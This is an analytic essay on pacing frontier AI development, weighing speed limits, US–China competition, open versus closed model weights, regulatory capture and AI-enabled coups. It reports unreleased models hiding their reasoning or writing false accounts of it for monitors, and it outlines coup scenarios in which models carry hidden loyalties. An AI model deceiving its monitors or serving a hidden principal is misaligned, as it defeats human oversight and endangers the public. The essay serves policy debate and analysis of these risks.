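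Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it captures at least some of the gains from more efficient training. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development.

There are good reasons for that doubt. Scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same text, and OpenAI could not reasonably share its source code with rivals. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, and somebody would have to keep it secret. The score also leaves out what a model learns late in training, and it is a poor guide to what a thousand copies could do together. It also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, because even small language models from several years ago predicted the next token better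 than people can but were much worse at nearly everything else.

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the first limit and named nobody to check compliance or punish violations. Altman and Brockman suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

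That is harsh, but a limit can't stop anyone until it has a number. The more useful part of the proposal would require the developer to show its safeguards work before going further, so uncertainty would count against continuing. How strict this would be depends on who judges the evidence. If each developer judged its own, the limit would be little more than self-certification. An outside body with the final say would have the kind of power that OpenAI refused to give CAISI in June.

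### The July letter and the September replies

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This was a smaller request than a slowdown, since a government might want the ability to slow AI down even if it hopes never to use it.

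The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay. Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wondered whether they would agree on what "slow" meant. Microsoft's Nadella also supported the idea, while Nvidia's Huang had dissented two days before the essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

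By the end of November, Amodei wanted a wait measured in days, while OpenAI wanted limits on capability. The two could be combined by using a jump in perplexity to decide which models have to wait, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed that. Musk's three words don't commit SpaceX to anything specific.

Governments have been vaguer about speed. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Those aims don't include a speed limit, though they could support one, for instance if companies had to disclose how much of their research is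 done by AI.

### Why ask for a law instead of slowing down alone?

Sacks responded to the September statements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were really after regulatory capture. A game with two players shows why a company might sincerely want a limit and still not adopt it alone. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

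| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

A binding limit can change that. If a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any developer that goes fast, going fast alone yields 2 instead of 4, and going fast together yields 0 instead of 2. Each developer then does better by being careful, whatever the other does, so both get 3 instead of the 2 they would get without the penalty.

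This answers Sacks only in part. A company that refuses to slow down alone isn't necessarily insincere, but a company that wanted to hold back its rivals could ask for the same law. Amodei also has a reason to stay ahead that the table leaves out. He thinks other companies copy good safety practices, especially from the leader, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing tech executives' manifestos, sees Anthropic's lead as a reason for caution about Amodei's plan, and argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei shouldn't be the one to choose the pace.

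The numbers in the table are also open to dispute. If going fast while a rival is careful carries a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin the fast developer too, its payoff might be 2.5 instead of 4. A developer that trusts its rival to be careful would then want to be careful as well, and reliable checks on each other might be enough without any penalty. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. For someone who believes the danger is that great, going fast is worse than being careful in either case.

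The companies' actions so far fit a mixture of these cases. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait on its own, and OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Both seem willing to accept some disadvantage to be cautious, even if others don't do the same, but Anthropic hasn't adopted the longer wait that it wants the law to require.

### A third developer, and China

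A third developer that the limit doesn't bind could go fast and overtake the other two while they are being careful. If it does, they get 1 each. If it stays behind, they get 3 each. Without any limit, everyone goes fast and gets 2. If the chance of being overtaken is *q*, the careful developers can each expect 3 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 3 − 2*q*, which is more than 2 only if *q* is below one half. At a 20% chance of being overtaken, they would expect 2.6 and should accept the limit. At 70%, they would expect 1.6 and should refuse it.

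An American law could bind Meta or any other American company, so the main worry is a Chinese developer. Sacks and others argue that slowing down would simply let China catch up. Amodei agrees that this limits what democracies can do on their own. He wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

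There is no agreed measure of that lead. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the strongest American models on sale, and American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Lifland thinks the lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he considers necessary. The roughly four months that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait might fit within the lead but could use up most of it. The year or two that Amodei hopes for probably wouldn't fit unless something also slowed China down.

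Amodei's main answer is export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips. In his November essay, he backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten them. He also argued that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agreed. In the game, such controls lower *q*, which makes it safer for American companies to be careful.

Recent evidence suggests that export controls can work. On 19 November a US rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres in other countries. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A setback of that size would more than offset a four-month American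 delay. But controls also give China a reason to build its own chips, and they may make it less willing to join the agreement that Amodei wants as his third step.

Slower American progress might slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs. The proposed wait would do little to limit this learning directly, because a company could still sell its new model at once. A rival could then start copying the model while the company's own researchers were waiting to use it.

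Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questions the fear behind the objection. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he asks how a small lead in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

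His second question is harder for Amodei to answer. Racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds, because a country that builds an uncontrollable system first has not won anything. But a modest lead could matter in cyberwarfare, where being a few months ahead in finding software flaws might let one country break into the other's networks.

The danger of losing control of AI gives the United States and China a reason to negotiate. As a small start, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't commit either country to limiting how fast it develops AI.

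### The price of waiting

Amodei doesn't pretend that delay is free. His father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

Suppose again that advanced AI would save a million lives a year and that a disaster could kill 100 million people. If a 60-day wait delayed that AI by 126 days, about 345,000 more people would die. The wait would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of the disaster by more than about 0.35 percentage points. Someone who thinks four months of safety work would achieve less than that should reject the wait.

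The economic cost could also be large. If advanced AI raised the world's growth rate from 3% to 6% a year, delaying that increase by 126 days would leave output about 1% lower than without the delay. That is more than $1 trillion a year at the current size of the world economy, and the loss would continue for years.

Both examples probably overstate the harm of Amodei's proposal, because hospitals and businesses could use each new model during its waiting period. Only the later models that it would have helped to build would be delayed. The estimates also make it hard to argue that the wait is both ruinous and pointless, because a wait that barely slows AI development wouldn't delay the cures by much.

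### Competition law

Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The most likely obstacle is the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Rivals that agree to release products later or improve them more slowly may break it, even if they mean well. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

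These cases make a private deal among AI companies risky, but they don't prevent limits on the speed of development. A company may slow down by itself, and companies may lobby together for a law. If Congress then set a waiting period, each company would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also pass an exemption that let developers coordinate on safety under government supervision, which would make OpenAI's plan for developers to agree on shared limits less legally risky.

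### Checking that companies wait

Whoever sets the limit must be able to check whether companies obey it. A waiting period is easier to check than many safety rules because checking it mainly requires finding out who used the model and for what. The computers that run the model keep records, which an embedded evaluator could search for forbidden work by the company's researchers.

The difficult cases would depend on how the rule defines its terms. An engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in a program that the company also uses for training. Researchers might have the new model write practice problems for an older one, then use the improved older model in their work. A company could also spread one large advance across ten models and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. A common measure such as perplexity would help with this problem, especially if the rule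 counted the total gain since the last model that completed its wait.

Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge how much a model had improved. They would still have to decide which work counted as research. A fixed cap would also become less effective over time, as a fixed compute threshold does.

Compliance with a limit is much harder to check across borders than within one country. China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and the United States would have to do the same. Each would worry that the inspectors were spies. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but their power consumption doesn't reveal whether the chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

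## Control by a few developers or access for everyone

While a model waits for approval or is delayed by a speed limit, only its developer has access to it. Zuckerberg thinks this is more dangerous than releasing the model, and *The Future is for Everyone* describes leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves as "the most dangerous scenario". Amodei fears what a few malicious people could do with such models, but he worries even more that established powers, mainly governments but also AI companies, could use AI to seize or keep control.

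### The argument for wide access

Zuckerberg's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who hold great power abuse it or make serious mistakes.
2. Restricting who can use the best models puts great power in a few hands.
3. When many people have strong AI, they keep one another in check.
4. Wide access is therefore safer than restriction.

He adds that no single AI could be good to everyone, because people want incompatible things and whoever trains it has to rank some values above others. He also argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when some people can afford much better lawyers than others. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair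 their own systems.

In July 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft made a related case for open weights in a signed statement (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August and read it as an attempt to prevent government limits. The signatories listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Meta, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

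The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that such models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Anyone can examine an open model for flaws, adapt it, and keep using it if the supplier raises its prices. Many of the signatories would also profit from the use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, and Microsoft rents those people computers. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the companies were sincere.

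### The argument for holding some abilities back

Amodei made the opposing case in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that killing a great many people takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur together. People who want to kill strangers usually lack the skill and discipline to make and release a plague, and anyone who could do it is probably a trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. A model that guided an average person through months of laboratory work would give people who want to kill the abilities of a trained biologist.

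In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. In response, the company added a second layer of protection, a classifier that detects and blocks answers about such weapons. But a developer can run such a filter only on its own servers. The open-weights signatories accept that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

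Their reply is fairly convincing for computer security. A programmer who finds a flaw can fix it once and send the fix to millions of machines. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used open models to repair its systems after a security incident. Amodei also sees some hope that defence could keep up with attack here. But many hospitals and small businesses install updates late, and a criminal needs to find only one of them.

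Biology is much less favourable to defenders. A virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine must be developed, manufactured and delivered to millions of people. Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent hacker therefore doesn't show that wide access would be safe in general.

### Do many users balance one another?

History supports the premise that people abuse unchecked power, but a small group's power can be checked. Democratic government, which is Zuckerberg's own model, restrains powerful people through courts, elections and a free press rather than by giving every citizen military power. His premise is therefore at least as good an argument for outside oversight of AI companies as for distributing what they make.

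Whether the second premise is true depends on what the restriction covers. If a law kept everyone outside five companies from using any strong model, those companies would become extremely powerful. But a rule that made models refuse to help build a virus would take very little power from ordinary people, who could still use the models to write contracts, learn chemistry or prepare a lawsuit.

The third premise has more serious problems. Rivals balance each other only if they have similar resources and the defender gets a chance to respond. Court cases meet the second condition, because each side hears the other's arguments before a judge decides, but they might not meet the first. Zuckerberg would give everyone a free version and auction extra computing power, so a tenant with one free agent might face a landlord who could afford a thousand. In an epidemic, the defender may get a chance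 to respond only when it is too late.

A billion agents may also be less varied than a billion people. If they all run on the same model, they may share a hidden flaw that none of them would catch in the others. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this by hoping for several developers whose models have different values. But he also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise their agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. That doesn't follow, because people often trust products whose flaws they can't see. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that he was redefining AI safety as a question of who has power instead of whether anyone can control the systems.

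Zuckerberg himself describes a case in which the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it ran on 1% of the world's computing power and nobody else had the improvement, it would have 100 units of effective computing power against 99 for everyone else combined. His remedy is for several companies to reach this stage at about the same time, while devoting most of their computing power to the public's own goals. That might work, but it would depend on lucky timing and on the restraint of a few large companies, which he wanted to avoid relying on.

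### How rare misuse adds up

Suppose one user in ten million would cause a catastrophe if a model made it possible. If ten million people use the model, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 63%, even though almost every user is harmless.

This assumes that the act is easy and that nothing stands in the way. Suppose instead that nine in ten of the people who would try give up or botch the work. Safeguards in the model stop 90% of the rest, and outside defences, such as vaccines or police, prevent half of the remaining attempts from becoming catastrophes. The results change a great deal:

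| Situation | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, no obstacles | 1 | 63% |
| The act is also difficult | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| The model also has safeguards | 0.01 | 1% |
| Outside defences also work half the time | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 billion users, all three obstacles | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 billion users, no safeguards in the model | 5 | 99% |

Protections that are adequate for ten million users may therefore be inadequate for a billion, and Zuckerberg wants to reach billions. The last row shows what could happen if an open-weights model became that popular and malicious users removed its safeguards. If wide access multiplies the number of potential attackers by 100, it must also improve defences enough to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded to keep the risk the same.

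Nobody knows the true rate of malicious users, and the rarity of past attacks, which reassures Zuckerberg, isn't enough to establish it. Suppose a million people had the necessary skills and none caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, 30 times the rate assumed here. People with those skills have also mostly been trained scientists, who may be less likely than the average user to want a massacre.

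Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that few killers would use the opportunity. Most are impulsive and may not want to spend months on careful work that might infect them too. He even thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers this weak protection, because terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been very patient.

In the table, each safeguard is a single barrier, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. A company that hosts the model can notice the attempts and close the account. But it may also be tempted to remove the filter to save money. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models.

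The same arithmetic applies to the developers. If each of five developers had a 2% chance of seriously abusing its power over some period, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. On these invented figures, the developers would be a greater danger than ten million users facing all three obstacles, but a smaller one than a billion users whose models had no safeguards. Giving the public access wouldn't remove the danger from the developers if they kept a stronger model for themselves.

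### What open weights add to the risk

A new open model is dangerous mainly to the extent that it lets people do harm they couldn't already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this added danger "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that existing research wasn't enough to measure it for most kinds of misuse.

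In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the risk of releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model before doing so. Its researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The modified model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. The test was sensible because it measured what the model could become after release. But OpenAI judged the result itself while wanting to release the model, and today's models are far more capable.

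Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large change. If every release increases an attacker's abilities by 10%, each looks almost harmless, but ten releases multiply those abilities by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. The marginal-risk argument doesn't help a developer that releases the first model with a dangerous ability.

Developers may be able to make open models safer by limiting what they learn. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed material about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of such material, and was not noticeably worse at other tasks. It could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The method is also less promising for preventing hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write good software.

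Closed models have already caused serious incidents. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, noted that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, but it let OpenAI switch the agents off. A company that suffered the same attack from an open model might have nobody to contact who could do that.

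### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often describe wide access as democratic. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguished four things they might mean:

- **Use:** more people can use AI.
- **Development:** more people can help design, build or adapt it.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money it makes.
- **Governance:** the people AI affects have more influence over decisions about it.

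A free service that Meta controls and a model with open weights differ on most of these:

| | Free service from Meta | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes, on Meta's terms | Yes, for people with suitable computers or a cheap host |
| Development | Very little | Yes |
| Profits | No, though users save money | Partly, since other companies can sell products based on the model |
| Governance | No | Not by itself, though users gain control over their own copies |

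The free service would reach more people than a large open model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, more than 60 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most people would therefore have to rent the open model from a company, but they could choose the company.

Users could leave Meta's service but might lose a great deal, because Zuckerberg wants each agent to understand its user's goals and "everything you care about". He promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see this information, but that doesn't guarantee that users can take it to a competitor. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* argues that people need "the right to leave, not merely the right to log in."

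Neither control by a few developers nor open access gives the public a vote. Zuckerberg says he shouldn't be the only person to decide how superintelligence is released, but he proposes giving more authority to Meta's directors. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control afterwards, but it alone decides whether to publish, and the people who may be harmed can't reverse that decision.

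Seger and colleagues give governance priority over the other three. A public might decide democratically to restrict access to some models, as it does with certain medicines, and releasing those models widely would then be undemocratic. They suggest that companies say "broad accessibility" when they only mean "available to everyone".

This is a useful correction, but democratic governance has its own problems. A majority might restrict a model because it dislikes what a minority does with it, and officials might call a restriction democratic when it mainly protects them from criticism. It is also unclear whose vote should count. American voters could decide whether an American company releases its weights, but the release would affect people everywhere.

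Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recalled that Zuckerberg had made similar promises about access before. In 2015, he defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries as a way to give everyone useful tools and information. United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar, where people had free access to the service but no say in how the company moderated it.

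Companies have tried to involve the public more directly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. In the Anthropic project, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for a model. These exercises can improve a company's decisions, but they don't give the public much power if the company is free to ignore the results.

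### How power can concentrate without regulation

Training a leading model requires huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and scarce experts. Few companies can afford all three, whatever the law allows. In February, Amodei said he was uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating in AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

A company can also increase its lead without buying competitors or asking for new rules if each model helps build the next. Suppose its internal model lets its researchers work twice as fast as they could with the model it sells. In one year, they would do as much research as outside researchers using the public model do in two.

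This concern became more pressing in late November. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic mathematician had used one unreleased model to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

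Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The companies might then sell what the models produce in science or business without giving customers access to the models. Other employees want to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covers training and its own use as well as release.

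Anthropic is right about that, because a model inside the company can still attack other computers, sabotage research or help an executive do something illegal. Keeping it internal also means fewer outsiders can notice a problem. But releasing a model that its own developer can't control wouldn't create Zuckerberg's balance of power, because people would have billions of agents that might not serve them. If the sources are right about these models, the choice between keeping them and sharing them leaves out the safer option of not building more until someone can control them.

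### How governments can add to it

Licensing can also concentrate power, because only licensed companies may compete. The cost of getting a licence may keep small companies out, and officials who can refuse one gain influence over the companies that need it. An official might, for example, ask a developer to make its chatbot more favourable to the president, without putting the request in writing.

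Governments can get such leverage without a licensing law. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept, but the company refused.

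On 3 March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to the summary of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the risk designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

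Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also pointed out that a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

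The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private company shouldn't decide how a democracy defends itself, but it can avoid that problem by buying from another company. The supply-chain label goes further because it also affects contractors that use Claude in the department's systems. A company that fears losing business this way may accept uses it thinks are wrong.

The case is awkward for both sides of the argument about access. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it controlled its model, so concentrated private power acted as a check on the government. If Claude had been an open model, the Pentagon could have run its own copy and removed the restrictions. Open weights would have prevented Anthropic from limiting the Pentagon's use of the model, but would not have protected Americans from surveillance. Congress could provide that protection by law, and Amodei has called for stronger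 civil liberties legislation.

### Using AI to seize power

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep records and engineers to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might secretly train a model to serve the company's chief executive, and the model might keep this hidden loyalty after the government bought it for the army. Or a small group might have exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

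The danger from exclusive access best supports Zuckerberg's fear that companies will keep models for themselves. But a free AI agent on a citizen's phone wouldn't stop an army of drones. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several institutions that can check one another, train models to refuse to help with a coup, and let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. For instance, a company could give the same model to the executive branch, Congress and the courts without giving it to everyone.

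Amodei's list of potential abusers starts with the Chinese Communist Party, which he thinks has the clearest path to AI-enabled tyranny. He then lists democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. The companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but they control data centres and could use their products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can deal with this, because its main purpose is to protect shareholders.

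He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. He also fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's help.

These warnings are more credible because they count against his own company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, noted that they also suit a company that sells itself as the safe choice, though he didn't think Amodei was insincere. Amodei wants democracies to gain a decisive lead in AI, but that would give a few governments and companies the kind of power he fears they could abuse. He compares AI in their hands to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

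### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

If people let AI systems make important decisions, power could pass from the public to the systems or to the companies that train them. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They reason that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would lead to deaths.

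Mills also listed some of Amodei's remarks. In February, Amodei had said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI once society has had time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

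His rivals disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Mills of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talked about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want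 to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by Mills's report.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is sound but hard to apply. A model that decides whether one family qualifies for welfare seems to be completing a task. But if it decides ten million cases a year and nobody can follow its reasoning, it is effectively making welfare policy. People could lose control this way without any voter or minister agreeing to hand it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Newsweek, fears a future in which nobody understands finance or politics any more.

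Amodei's point about his rivals is also somewhat persuasive. Wang rejects a handover, but Zuckerberg accepts in his essay that a self-improving AI would direct its own goals. He calls this "not inherently harmful" as long as people keep the balance of power, and he wants Meta to give such systems enough computing power to stay competitive. He also thinks developers should watch these systems closely and coordinate if they behave harmfully. The companies seem to disagree more about how to describe AI making more decisions than about whether it should.

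### Between closed and open release

In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly calls control by an elite or distribution by Meta a false choice. Seger and colleagues describe several options between secrecy and open release. A developer can host a model and let anyone send requests, give access only to vetted users, or publish some components and withhold others. It can also release a model in stages, watching how people use a weaker version before offering a stronger one.

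Many people can benefit from a model that only a few are allowed to use. Relatively few people need a model that designs drugs, and such a model could also design poisons. Licensed laboratories could use it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. Similarly, a developer could give hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain common software early access to a model that finds software flaws.

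A drawback of vetting is that the developer or the government has to choose who qualifies. A large bank can prove it is trustworthy more easily than a student or an activist in an authoritarian country can. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an outside body to make the decisions would help.

Partial access can also fail quickly. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, to prevent misuse, but the weights leaked within about a week. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that copied a subject or style in generated images, and an outsider reproduced the technique in 11 days. Seger and colleagues conclude that people should judge a restriction by its likely effect, not by the developer's intent. A hosted service would have avoided the LLaMA leak, because the researchers would never have held the weights, but it wouldn't have stopped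 someone from reproducing the Google technique.

Delayed open release is another compromise. A developer could offer a model as a service for a year, learn how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. By then, software owners would have had time to fix many of the flaws the model could find. Users would get a model nobody could take away from them, though not the best one available.

The delay would protect people only while nobody else offered an equally capable open model. If a Chinese company released one after six months, the second half of a one-year delay would achieve little. A year might also be too short for biological risks, because new vaccines and better ventilation take longer to roll out than a software update.

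A developer could therefore release its model weights once a particular defence is in place, rather than on a set date. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports a law requiring suppliers to screen orders. A developer worried about biological misuse could keep its weights private until such a law was in force and a repeat of the test showed that nearly all suppliers refused the order.

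## The charge that strict rules protect the largest companies

When Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, he means that the rules it supports would serve the company instead of the public. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over who enters the market, restrictions on substitutes, and fixed prices. For AI developers, a licence requirement could control entry, and limits on open-weight models could restrict a substitute.

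Stigler thought small groups tend to win these contests because each member has more at stake. Suppose a rule lets five companies overcharge 300 million users by $1 a year. Each company gains $60 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each user loses too little to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile. He tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where many farmers used them and where they were less of a threat to railways.

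The theory describes a tendency, with exceptions. In 1978, Congress deregulated the airlines even though most of them wanted to keep the regulations that protected them. Judging whether a particular AI rule serves the big developers requires evidence about that rule.

### Three different accusations

People use "regulatory capture" for at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Large companies want rules in order to exclude rivals.** Internal documents could show this. So could lobbying for a provision that burdens smaller competitors without making anything safer. Support for exempting small companies would count against it.
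- **Rules exclude rivals whatever anyone intended.** An economist could compare how many companies enter the market before and after a law, or in places with and without one. Motives don't matter here.
- **Large companies weaken the rules they say they want.** The evidence would come from comparing their speeches with their draft bills. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on capture, call this kind "corrosive".

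Weakening rules usually makes them cheaper to follow, which works against a company that wants rules to keep competitors out. But a bill could be both weak and a barrier to competitors if it required expensive paperwork while making it hard for the government to stop any company.

There is decent evidence from another industry that rules can exclude rivals by accident. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied websites just after the European Union's data-protection law took effect in 2018. Sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and because they tended to drop the small ones, the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. But that law covered companies of nearly every size, while the main American proposals for frontier AI exempt small developers from most duties.

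### The fixed-cost argument

Sacks, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, objects that Amodei's latest plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A fixed cost doesn't grow with sales. For example, testing a model for knowledge of bioweapons costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

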